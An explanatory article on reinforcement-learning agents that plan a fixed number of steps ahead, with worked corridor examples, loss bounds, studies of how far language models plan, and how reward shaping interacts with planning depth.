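# Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and the rewards they can learn from

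## What is a planner with a fixed horizon?

A planner with a fixed horizon is an agent that compares its possible actions by their consequences over a set number of steps and ignores anything later. For example, a warehouse robot might simulate its next ten moves, make one move, and then simulate the next ten again from its new position.

Designers limit lookahead mainly because long lookahead takes a lot of computation. An agent that chooses among four actions at each step has 1,048,576 possible ten-step sequences. It can save work when different sequences lead to the same situation, but in large problems this rarely saves enough. People face similar limits, and researchers use the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making by people or machines with limited computation, memory or foresight.

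A planner with a fixed horizon looks a set number of steps ahead, and rewards beyond that point don't affect its choice, however large they are. It may therefore learn nothing, or the wrong behaviour, from rewards that would work well for an agent without this limit. To behave well, it then needs either a longer horizon or different rewards.

### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical feedback. Farahmand (2025) describes the field's problem as how an intelligent system should act to do as well as possible in the long term. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which describes its situation. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The new state may depend partly on chance, so the environment has transition probabilities,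 where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. If these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. As Devidze explains in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the agent gets rewards and has to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible, rather than being programmed to solve the task.

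"As much as possible" needs a definition when rewards arrive at different times. The usual one uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward on the first step counts in full, a reward on the second is multiplied by γ, a reward on the third by γ², and so on. The agent's return is the sum of these discounted rewards. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) motivates discounting by noting that it gives the agent a reason to collect reward sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

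*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the value of action a in state s under a policy π as the expected return from taking a in s and following π thereafter. The optimal action value is the same quantity when the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest optimal value in each state. Textbooks call this choice "greedy", which can mislead newcomers because the optimal value already includes all discounted future rewards.

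### The d-step value

A fixed-horizon planner puts a cheaper number in place of the optimal action value. Its planning depth d is the number of future rewards that it counts. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, define the d-step value by a recursion:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_0(s,a) = 0.$$

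With no steps left, every action has a value of 0. With one step left, an action's value is its expected immediate reward. With two steps left, its value is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the best one-step value in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Each further step adds one more reward. An agent of depth 0 therefore acts at random, and an agent of depth 1 chooses the action with the highest expected immediate reward. As the depth d grows, the values approach the optimal ones.

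The agent computes these values for its present state and takes the action with the highest one. It then discards the rest of the plan and plans again from the new state, to the full depth d. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls planning at the moment of action "decision-time" planning and offline planning "background" planning. Control engineers call much the same routine model predictive control.

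The zero at the bottom of the recursion means that the planner assigns no value to anything after step d. Some planners replace the zero with an estimate of future value, called a leaf evaluation, and the quality of that estimate then matters as much as the depth.

Sorg and colleagues' agents also have to learn the transition probabilities. They count how often each action led from one state to another, and until they have tried an action they assume it changes nothing. Such an agent can choose badly because its model is wrong or because its lookahead is short. We can isolate the effect of lookahead by considering an agent with a perfect model in a very small world.

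### A corridor with two exits

An agent moves along a row of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It receives a reward of 1 for moving left out of cell 1 and 10 for moving right out of cell 7, and either move ends the task. All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

From cell 3 the agent needs three moves to leave on the left and five to leave on the right. The recursion works inward from the exits. Stepping out of cell 1 is worth 1, so heading for that exit is worth 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 3. On the other side, stepping out of cell 7 is worth 10, and the same calculation gives 9 in cell 6, 8.1 in cell 5, 7.29 in cell 4 and 6.561 in cell 3. An optimal agent goes right. A fixed-horizon planner in cell 3 does the following:

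| Planning depth d | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 3 or 4 | 0.81 | 0 | left |
| 5 or 6 | 0.81 | 6.561 | right |
| 7 or more | 5.314 | 6.561 | right |

At depths 1 and 2 neither exit is close enough to count, so the agent is indifferent. Sorg and colleagues' agents break ties at random, so a depth-2 agent wanders among cells 3, 4 and 5 until it enters cell 2 or cell 6, where an exit is within two moves, and then it walks out. Starting from cell 3, it has a one in four chance of leaving by the right-hand exit. A depth-3 agent does worse, despite its extra step of lookahead, because it never reaches that exit. It goes left at once, plans again in cell 2, goes left again, and leaves with a reward of 1.

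At depth 5, the planner counts the larger reward and chooses right instead. The change is abrupt because the value of right jumps from 0 at depth 4 to 6.561 at depth 5.

In the last row of the table, a step to the left becomes worth 5.314, because with seven moves the agent can step left, turn round and still walk out on the right, which brings 10 on the seventh move. Going right is still better. Because the recursion takes a maximum, the value of a first step depends on the best continuation, so the value of a bad first step depends on how well the agent could repair it.

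The depth an agent needs also depends on its position. A depth of 4 is enough in cell 4, but the agent needs a depth of 7 in cell 1. A depth-5 planner chooses correctly in cell 3 but would take the left exit if it started in cell 1. Depth 7 is the smallest that makes the planner optimal in every cell of this corridor. Sorg and colleagues do the same calculation for a small grid world in which an agent forages for food. The longest lookahead any state requires to reach a reward is 8 steps, so they treat agents of depth 8 and 9 as unlimited.

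### Depth, discounting and the length of the task

Researchers use "horizon" to mean the number of steps an agent plans ahead, how far ahead rewards still carry much weight after discounting, or the length of the task. The corridor example shows why it is useful to distinguish these meanings.

A discount factor works as a gradual horizon. At 0.9, the weight of a reward halves about every seven steps, and the weights of all future steps add up to 10, so people sometimes speak of an effective horizon of ten steps. But no reward ever drops out of the sum. With unlimited lookahead and a discount factor of 0.3, the corridor agent goes left, because the left exit is worth 0.09 and the right exit only 0.081. A depth-4 planner also goes left, but because the right exit is beyond its horizon. If the reward on the right rises from 10 to 10,000, the right exit is worth 81 to the discounting agent, which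 now goes right. The depth-4 planner still goes left, since no reward beyond its horizon can affect its choice, however large. The two agents are equivalent only at the extreme, when a discount factor of 0 or a depth of 1 leaves nothing but the immediate reward.

The length of the task is a property of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the horizon in this sense as the number of decisions to be made, which may be infinite. If the corridor closed after four moves, no agent could get from cell 3 to the right exit, and going left would be optimal. The depth-4 planner's comparison of 0.81 against 0 would then be correct, but the same comparison is a mistake in the open-ended corridor. An agent that plans correctly for a four-move task also counts down as it moves, planning three moves ahead after the first move and two after the second, whereas a fixed-horizon planner looks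 ahead to its full depth at every step.

Experimenters set the three numbers independently. Sorg and colleagues ran agents with planning depths of 0 to 9 and a discount factor of 0.99, and measured their performance over 200,000 steps. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount factor of 0.95 and designed their rewards with a criterion that counts only the immediate reward. They reset the environment after 30 steps, so 30 is the length of an episode, not a planning depth.

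### Planners that look ahead and learners that look at themselves

The maximum in Sorg and colleagues' recursion carries an assumption, namely that after the first action the agent will do the best it can for the remaining d − 1 steps. A different d-step value drops this assumption. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), fix a policy π and define

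$$Q^{\pi}_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, Q^{\pi}_{h-1}(s',\pi(s')), \qquad Q^{\pi}_0(s,a) = R(s,a).$$

This is the expected discounted reward over a few steps if the agent takes action a now and then follows π.

The subscripts mean different things in different papers. In Sorg and colleagues' notation, level 0 contains no reward and level 1 contains the immediate reward. In the 2021 notation, level 0 already contains the immediate reward, and level h contains h + 1 rewards, so a planning depth d that counts rewards corresponds to h = d − 1. The general formula in the 2024 paper by Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla also sums from step 0 to step h, which would give two rewards at h = 1, but the paper's worked-out version of that case includes only the immediate reward, so its depth is d = 1.

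Devidze and colleagues' 2024 paper uses the few-step value to describe a learner. The learner estimates how much reward each action brings over the next few steps under its current policy, shifts the policy towards the actions that score higher, and repeats. The paper analyses a gradual and an abrupt version. In the gradual version, the policy stores a preference for every action in every state and turns the preferences into probabilities. Each update adjusts the preferences slightly in the direction the few-step values indicate. In the abrupt version, the learner switches to the highest-scoring action in each state, breaking ties at random.

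In both versions, the horizon applies to the policy update, not to a search through alternative futures before acting. An action gets credit only for rewards that arrive within d steps of it, so its later consequences cannot change the policy. Devidze and colleagues mean this when they describe learners with different "planning budgets".

With d = 1 the abrupt learner and the planner behave identically, since no later actions enter the comparison. At greater depths they can differ. For example, a learner in the corridor might count three rewards and have a current policy of going right everywhere. From cell 3, one step left followed by two steps right leads to cell 4, and three steps right lead to cell 6. Neither path gives any reward, so the two actions tie. A planner of depth 3 prefers to go left from cell 3 because it can plan to continue to the left exit, which the learner's policy would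 never do. The same holds at depth 4. When the actions tie, the abrupt learner chooses between them with equal probability, so half the time it gives up going right, which was already optimal.

If the learner starts from the opposite policy, always left, the first update doesn't change the policy in cell 3, even with an unlimited horizon. A step to the right from cell 3 is worth only 0.656, because the policy then goes left from cell 4 and exits at the left end on the fifth move. A step to the left is worth 0.81. Improvement has to begin at the far end, in cell 7, where stepping out to the right is worth 10. The policy changes there on the first update, in cell 6 on the second, and in cell 3 on the fifth.

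With a window of three or four rewards, that last change never happens. The right exit is five moves from cell 3, so a step to the right from there scores 0 on every update. Many standard learning algorithms avoid this problem by storing an estimate of each state's long-run value and adding the estimate for the state where the window ends to the counted rewards. A learner without such estimates needs either a longer window or rewards that arrive sooner, which reward shaping tries to provide.

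## How much does a limited horizon cost?

A short horizon can leave a planner indifferent, because no reward lies within the horizon, or make it choose a nearer, smaller reward. In cell 3, the corridor agent is indifferent at depths 1 and 2 and takes the smaller reward at depths 3 and 4.

Planning further ahead sometimes makes behaviour worse before it makes it better, because an agent that heads for the wrong reward can collect less than one that is indifferent between its actions. When the corridor agent starts from cell 3, its discounted reward averages 1.92 at depth 2, but only 0.81 at depth 3, before rising to 6.561 at depth 5. Extra depth reveals rewards in order of distance, whatever their size, so the agent can see a reward that favours a bad action several steps before it sees one that favours a good action.

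### A bound on the loss

A planner's performance can dip as its depth grows, but the loss at any given depth is limited. Suppose the planner adds a leaf evaluation where its lookahead stops, and that this estimate is wrong by at most ε in any state. Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that d-step lookahead is the same as one-step lookahead with a better estimate. That estimate is the value of the best plan for the remaining d − 1 steps, with the leaf evaluation added at the end.

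Each step back from the leaves multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor γ, and neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can enlarge it. The planner's value for each action in its present state is therefore within γ^d ε of the optimal value. At worst, it overrates a bad action by that amount and underrates the best action by the same amount, which makes its choice 2γ^d ε worse than the best one. It may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of all these mistakes is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a single one. Writing V* for the optimal value and π_d for the planner's policy, we get

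$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_d}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^d \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states the d = 1 case, a standard result, as a lemma. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the multi-step version to Bertsekas.

The formula shows that deeper lookahead and more accurate leaf estimates can substitute for each other. With a discount factor of 0.95, making the leaf estimate ten times more accurate improves the guarantee as much as 45 extra steps of lookahead. Game programs use both. Bertsekas describes how AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches many moves ahead and then uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It plays far better this way than when the network chooses moves without search.

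Without a leaf estimate, the guarantee is weak. If states can be worth up to 10, a planner that assigns 0 to everything beyond its horizon has a leaf error of up to 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is then 400 × 0.95^d, which doesn't fall below 1 until d = 117. An agent with four actions has about 10^70 action sequences of that length.

The bound is weak partly because its factor of 2 allows for errors in opposite directions. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) proves that the factor can't be lowered in general for tasks without discounting, where the expected number of steps replaces 1/(1 − γ). In its example, an agent moving along a chain of states can leave without penalty or continue for a penalty of slightly less than 2ε. If the agent overestimates the penalty for leaving by ε and underestimates the future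 penalty from the next state by ε, it continues, and it incurs the penalty again at every link. But a planner with no leaf estimate and no negative rewards can only underestimate the total reward, so the factor of 2 disappears and 104 steps are enough instead of 117.

Even this sharper bound overestimates the depth many tasks need. In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, it requires 44 steps to guarantee a loss below 1, although a depth of 7 gives optimal choices in every cell. The bound allows for the largest possible error at every step, whereas a planner only needs to rank the best action first. Bertsekas notes that in any finite problem with discounting, long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy, however bad the leaf estimate. A finite problem has a smallest gap between the best action and the next best, and once lookahead reduces the errors to less than half that gap, they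 can't change the ranking.

All of this assumes the planner has a perfect model of its environment. *TD-M(PC)²* also gives a bound that allows for model error, with one term that adds up over the steps of the plan. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, warn that long simulated futures can amplify a model's mistakes, and they penalize every step of lookahead during training.

The bound in *TD-M(PC)²* has 1 − γ^d in the denominator instead of 1 − γ. This fits an agent that carries out its whole plan before planning again, a case that *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses. Such an agent relies on its leaf estimate only once every d steps. With a perfect model and the earlier numbers, it would need to plan 60 steps ahead instead of 117. Planning again after every move therefore has a worse guarantee in this idealised case, but it lets the agent correct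 for surprises.

### Rewards just beyond the horizon

A bound only rules out larger losses. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss can be very large, using a task in which all the reward lies just beyond the planner's horizon. The planner counts k rewards, so its planning depth is k.

At each decision point in the task, the agent chooses between a good action and a decoy, and either choice leads through k moves without reward. On move k + 1, the good branch gives a reward of R and the decoy branch gives none, and both then reach the next decision point. A planner that looks k moves ahead finds no reward on either branch, so the two actions tie. Wang and colleagues assume that the planner breaks ties in favour of the decoy, so it never receives a reward.

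In an episode of H moves, the loss is R times (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down. For example, a depth-2 planner in an episode of 31 moves misses ten rewards. A depth-3 planner would collect all ten, but it would miss them too if each were one step further away.

The planner loses the entire reward only under some tie-breaking rules. A planner that broke ties at random would choose the good action half the time and collect half the reward on average. But if the task is changed so that the decoy's first move gives a reward of R/100, a planner of any depth up to k always chooses the decoy, however it breaks ties, and earns one hundredth of the optimal total.

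The same construction gives a check on the earlier bound. Suppose there are infinitely many decision points, the discount factor is 0.95, and R is set so that no state is worth more than 10. A planner of depth 44 can still lose slightly more than 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 on all tasks with these numbers therefore takes at least 45 steps, compared with the 104 that the sharper bound requires. That bound is loose for most tasks, but it is off by little more than a factor of two for the worst ones.

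Wang and colleagues focus mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, when they are used as agents. They argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to choosing the action with the highest local score at each step, such as the one that looks most plausible. They prove that an agent that chooses this way can do arbitrarily badly. In their example, the agent takes the higher-scoring of two actions, which leads to no reward, and misses an arbitrarily large reward that it could have reached one move after the other action.

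A wider search doesn't remove the problem, because beam search keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring partial sequences, and enough high-scoring decoys will push out the right action at the first step. In the two-action example, looking at one more reward is enough. Wang and colleagues call this lookahead with k = 1, but they count two rewards in the proof, so it corresponds to a planning depth of 2.

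These proofs assume nothing about how the local score relates to long-run value. If an agent scored each action by its optimal value, it could act optimally by choosing greedily at every step. So whether step-by-step choice fails in practice depends on how much information about the future the score contains, which only experiments on actual models can settle.

### What greedy choice costs in practice

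Wang and colleagues ran such experiments on questions that an agent answers using a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. The agent starts from an entity named in the question and follows relations until it reaches an answer. For every question, they supplied a part of the graph that contained at least one valid path, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

The researchers tested four models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, LLaMA 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) in two existing agent frameworks and changed only the rule for choosing the next link. The single-step rule takes the link with the highest score. Beam search keeps eight partial paths. The lookahead rule simulates two steps for each candidate link, picking the highest-scoring link after the first step. FLARE, their own method, builds a search tree of possible paths up to three steps long and has a language model score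 whole paths. It then takes one step and plans again.

| Rule | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Traps chosen | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The columns for the datasets CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA give the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over models and frameworks. A trap is a first link that scores well but leads away from the answer or makes the path much longer. Recovery is the share of runs that still reach the answer after their first wrong step.

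Two steps of lookahead raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points over single-step choice, but the advantage over beam search was less consistent. In Think-on-Graph, one of the frameworks, lookahead did slightly worse than beam search on GrailQA with all four models.

The trap and recovery figures are good evidence that lookahead helps an agent avoid traps, but they don't show how common traps are. The trap figures presumably cover only questions where a trap exists. If the single-step agent fell into traps on 55.6% of all questions and recovered from 5.4% of its errors, it could answer at most about 47% correctly, yet its averages are between 59.8% and 78.2%.

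The paths are also short. Most WebQSP questions need one or two links, and CWQ questions typically need two to four. The experiments therefore show that choosing greedily hurts performance even over a few steps, but they provide little evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action, succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task in 200.

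Liu and colleagues found something similar in ALFWorld with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. ReAct succeeded in 17.1% of tasks, and adding simulated lookahead without further training raised this to 35.7%. Training on expert demonstrations, without explicit lookahead, gave 67.9%. Their full method, which combines training and lookahead, reached 85.1%. Training can evidently build considerable foresight into an agent's immediate choices.

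### Do language models plan only one step ahead?

Wang and colleagues made their single-step agent choose greedily. Their results measure how much worse the agent does under this rule, but don't show whether language models follow it when nobody imposes it. The four models also predate reasoning models, which write out long intermediate text before they answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested the question more directly. They had language models play four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, and studied 14 model configurations whose full reasoning text was available, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-OSS. GPT-5 converted each reasoning text into a tree of the moves and replies the player considered. On a sample of 140 texts, its trees closely matched those of a human annotator.

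The deepest line in a search tree averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, counting both players' moves. Earlier researchers estimated four to six moves for people playing the same game, but the comparison is rough because they inferred people's search from their moves rather than from written reasoning. Language models that considered more candidate moves won more often. After accounting for the number of candidate moves, searching deeper made no detectable difference.

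Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree predicted the move a model chose. They compared a rule that uses the whole tree, passing values back from its deepest positions, with a short-sighted rule that scores only the position right after the player's own move. The short-sighted rule predicted better for all 13 configurations with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the short-sighted rule was right in 1,236 cases and the full-tree rule in 512.

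Researchers also edited the reasoning text of three models and had each model choose its move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The longer lines of play that the models wrote out had little effect on their choices.

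This supports part of Wang and colleagues' claim. The short-sighted rule is a depth-1 planner with a leaf evaluation, because it scores a position by the threats on the board, including the opponent's. That score already contains some information about the future. The evidence comes from one game. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines of play may be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable further ahead.

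Other studies look for planning in a model's internal activity rather than in its written output. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), researchers used this activity to predict the model's later reasoning steps. For the next two steps, the correct continuation was among their top five predictions more than half the time. Predictions further ahead were that accurate only in tasks with a regular pattern. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that the signal drops sharply with distance, but it grew stronger as the model wrote more. A model may therefore commit to a plan only after it has started writing.

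*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests internal planning on graph problems of increasing depth. Given a few worked examples, every model performed close to chance at depth 5 except the newer GPT-5.4, which failed at depth 8.

Finishing a long task doesn't reveal how many steps ahead an agent plans. A depth-1 agent can walk down a corridor of any length if its score rises with every step towards the exit. The best models of 2026 complete tasks that are very long compared with these depths. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. But an agent that writes software may not need to plan far ahead, because it gets error messages and test results as it works, can keep a written plan, and can undo many of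 its mistakes.

To measure planning depth, researchers need tasks in which an early choice is irreversible and its consequences appear only after a known number of steps, as in Wang and colleagues' construction. They also need to see which considerations affected the choice. Chen and colleagues had to leave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 out of their analysis because the developers release only summaries of those models' reasoning. "Greedy with a fairly good score" reasonably describes how the open models in Chen and colleagues' analysis play one board game. Wang and colleagues' claim remains a hypothesis for frontier agents on long tasks.

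## Which rewards can a short-sighted agent learn from?

A planner of depth d can learn the target policy from a reward function if, in every state the agent might enter, the policy's action has a higher d-step value than any other action. A tie isn't enough, because the planner may choose the wrong action. In the corridor, a depth of 5 is enough for an agent that starts in cell 3, because it never enters cells 1 and 2. An agent that can start anywhere, or stray while it explores, needs a depth of 7.

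If the horizon is too short for the agent to learn from the rewards, the designer can change the rewards instead of lengthening the horizon. Suitable rewards are easier to find once the condition they must satisfy is written as a set of inequalities.

### The condition as a set of inequalities

Let Q^π_d(s, a) be the d-step value of taking action a in state s and then following the target policy π. The optimality gap of action a at depth d is how much worse it does than the target action:

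$$\delta_d(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_d(s,\pi(s)) - Q^{\pi}_d(s,a).$$

Devidze shows that this gap is linear in the reward function. After the first action the policy is fixed, so the rewards affect what the agent collects but not where it goes. The value of a first action is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards, where each reward's weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent collects it within d steps. The gap is the difference between two such sums, so it is also a weighted sum of the rewards.

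Requiring every gap to be positive therefore gives one linear inequality for each state and each action other than the target action. The corridor has seven of them at each depth. At depth 2, the one for cell 4 is

$$R(4,\text{right}) + 0.9\,R(5,\text{right}) > R(4,\text{left}) + 0.9\,R(3,\text{right}).$$

Standard software can solve thousands of such inequalities at once. In a task that never ends, one obvious solution is to give a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. A wrong action then reduces the total reward by exactly 1, whatever the planning depth. This can fail in a task that ends, because the agent can keep collecting rewards by taking a detour that postpones the end.

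Rewards chosen without any such calculation rarely work. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. Only 5,000, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal, even for an agent with no limit on how far ahead it plans.

Sowerby and colleagues then used linear inequalities to find better rewards, but with discount factors instead of planning depths. Their program looks for rewards between −1 and 1 that make the target action best by as wide a margin as possible, both at the environment's own discount factor and at a lower one. In the grid world, the rewards it found led to 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 learning steps, compared with 83,666 for the standard textbook rewards. Agents learned fastest from rewards designed for an intermediate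 value of the lower discount factor, rather than the lowest possible value.

### When the agent plans its later steps too

The inequalities assume that the agent follows the target policy after its first action, but a fixed-horizon planner picks the best continuation, which may differ from the target policy at every step. The planner's d-step value contains a maximum over actions, so it isn't linear in the rewards.

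One condition can hold while the other fails. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 to every rightward move inside the corridor and leaves the two exit rewards unchanged. At depth 3, going right from cell 3 brings three bonuses, worth 0.542. Going left and then right twice brings two bonuses, worth 0.342, so the inequality for cell 3 holds. But a depth-3 planner also considers going left three times, with the third move taking it out of the corridor. This is worth 0.81, so it goes left. When it plans again in cell 1, going right, returning and then leaving is worth 1.01, compared with 1 for leaving at once, so it steps back to cell 2. There it turns left again, and it repeats these two moves forever without leaving the corridor.

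The agent goes left from cell 3 because it plans to take the left exit from cell 1, where the target action is to go right. With one step remaining, going right from cell 1 brings 0.2 and leaving brings 1, so the inequality for cell 1 fails at depth 1. This suggests a stronger condition that also covers planners, which is that the gaps are positive in every state at every depth from 1 to d. The target action is then the best last step of any plan, which makes it the best second-to-last step too, and so on back to the first. The planner therefore picks the target action at every step, and the two kinds of value are equal. The designer still has only linear inequalities to solve, but d times as many.

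This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the bonus of 0.2, a planner of depth 5 makes the right choice in cell 3 because the reward of 10 outweighs everything else, even though the inequality for cell 1 fails at depth 1.

### A bonus that suits one depth and fails another

The size of the bonus determines which planners it helps. An agent that starts in cell 3 behaves as follows:

| Bonus for each rightward move | Depth 1 or 2 | Depth 3 or 4 | Depth 5 or more |
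|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wanders | leaves on the left | leaves on the right |
| 0.2 | leaves on the right | never leaves | leaves on the right |
| 2 | leaves on the right | leaves on the right | leaves on the right |
| 3 | leaves on the right | never leaves | never leaves |

With a bonus of 0.2, a depth-4 planner fails in much the same way as a depth-3 planner, except that it already turns back in cell 2.

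With a bonus of 3, planners of depth 1 and 2 act optimally. A depth-1 planner chooses between rewards of 3 and 0 inside the corridor, and between 10 and 0 in cell 7. A depth-2 planner also leaves from cell 7, because leaving is worth 10 and stepping back and returning is worth only 2.7.

At depth 3, the planner in cell 7 can plan to step back, return and then leave. This is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.8, compared with 10 for leaving at once, so it steps back to cell 6. It then returns to cell 7, collecting 3, makes the same comparison and steps back again. It never leaves, although every plan it makes in cell 7 ends with leaving. It therefore earns nothing under the designer's reward, which is worse than taking the left exit.

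Looking further ahead doesn't help. An agent with unlimited foresight also keeps moving back and forth between cells 6 and 7, because doing so forever is worth 14.2, starting from cell 7. The bonus makes the wrong behaviour optimal, and it works only for agents that plan too few steps ahead to exploit it.

A smaller bonus solves the problem. An agent that steps back and returns gets one bonus a move later, worth 0.9 times its size. It also delays the final reward by two moves, reducing its value from 10 to 8.1. The detour is therefore worthwhile only if the bonus is above about 2.11. The bonus must also be more than 1, or a depth-1 planner in cell 1 would take the left exit. Any bonus between these limits satisfies the inequalities in every cell at every depth.

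Such a range doesn't always exist. With a discount factor of 0.99, delay reduces a reward's value so little that the upper limit falls to about 0.2, while the lower limit stays at 1, so no single bonus size works in every cell at every depth. Bonuses that vary from cell to cell can still work, and potential-based shaping is a systematic way of choosing them.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in agents trained to play a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player has to eat all the food without being caught by a ghost. The agents received 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 practice games, agents with only these rewards won 0.6% of the time, and agents that also received 1 for each piece of food won 78.0%. Agents that received both the food reward and 1 for each move they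 survived won only 2.5%. They concentrated on dodging the ghost, and after 2,500 games they still won only 12.9%.

An agent can eat each piece of food only once, but it can keep collecting survival rewards for as long as it avoids the ghost. By 2,500 games, agents with no extra rewards won 96.0% of the time and agents rewarded for food won 98.4%. The food rewards mainly made learning faster, while agents given survival rewards learned a different behaviour.

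### How far apart rewards can lie

Designers can stop an agent from collecting the same bonus endlessly by giving each bonus only once. The state then has to record which bonuses the agent has already received. The spacing of the bonuses also matters, because an agent with no reward within its planning horizon has no reason to prefer one direction over another.

Zhai and colleagues analyse this for deterministic tasks in which every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order, and no subgoal can be visited twice. They compute values by value iteration, which applies the d-step recursion to all states at once, so each state has its k-step value after k rounds. If only the goal carries a reward, the number of rounds that guarantees success is the distance from the start to the goal. If the subgoals carry rewards too, that number is the longest distance between consecutive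 rewards. In their example, a small maze with two subgoals, rewarding the subgoals reduces the number of rounds from 8 to 3.

A fixed-horizon planner's depth must likewise be at least the longest distance between rewards. If the goal is D moves away, a depth-d planner needs at least D/d − 1 one-off rewards on the way, rounded up. The right exit is five moves from cell 3, so a planner of depth 5 needs none, and a planner of depth 3 or 4 needs one. A planner of depth 2 needs two, for example on entering cells 5 and 7. A planner of depth 1 needs four, one for each cell on the way.

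The rewards must also be large enough to beat any competing reward within the horizon. If a depth-3 planner's only one-off reward is in cell 6, that reward must be more than 1, because the left exit gives a reward of 1 and is just as far from cell 3. Zhai and colleagues also find that when different routes pass different subgoals, the agent reaches the goal with less computation but may take a longer route to pick up rewards.

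Closely spaced rewards don't guarantee fast learning. Sowerby and colleagues tested a chain of 60 states with a reward of 1 at the far end and −1 at all the others. When they made every third state a subgoal by softening its penalty to −0.7, the agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal than when they were equal. Rising rewards counteract discounting and give the agent a reason to keep moving forward.

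### The reward horizon

So far, the planner's depth has been fixed, and the designer has had to find rewards that suit it. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) instead start from the rewards and ask how much lookahead they require. They call this amount the reward horizon.

Their definition uses the critical region, which is the set of states an agent can reach from its starting state by following the optimal policy. A task has a reward horizon of H if it meets two conditions:

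1. For any state in the critical region, solving a shortened task that starts there and ends after H steps gives the optimal first action for the full task, except with a small chance of error.
2. In these shortened tasks, the random variation in returns is limited relative to the difference in average return between the best policy and any competitor.

The first condition requires that the rewards within H steps be enough to identify the right action. The second ensures that an agent can learn which action that is from a reasonable number of trials. If the best action is only slightly better on average and the returns vary widely, an agent may need a very large number of samples to notice the difference.

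The corridor contains no randomness, so only the first condition matters. Its critical region is cells 3 to 7, and its reward horizon is 5. A bonus of 2 for each rightward move reduces the reward horizon to 1. A bonus of 3 reduces it to 3, but the optimal policy is then to move back and forth without leaving. The reward horizon is defined relative to the rewards the agent is given, so an agent with a short one can learn quickly but may not learn what the designer wanted.

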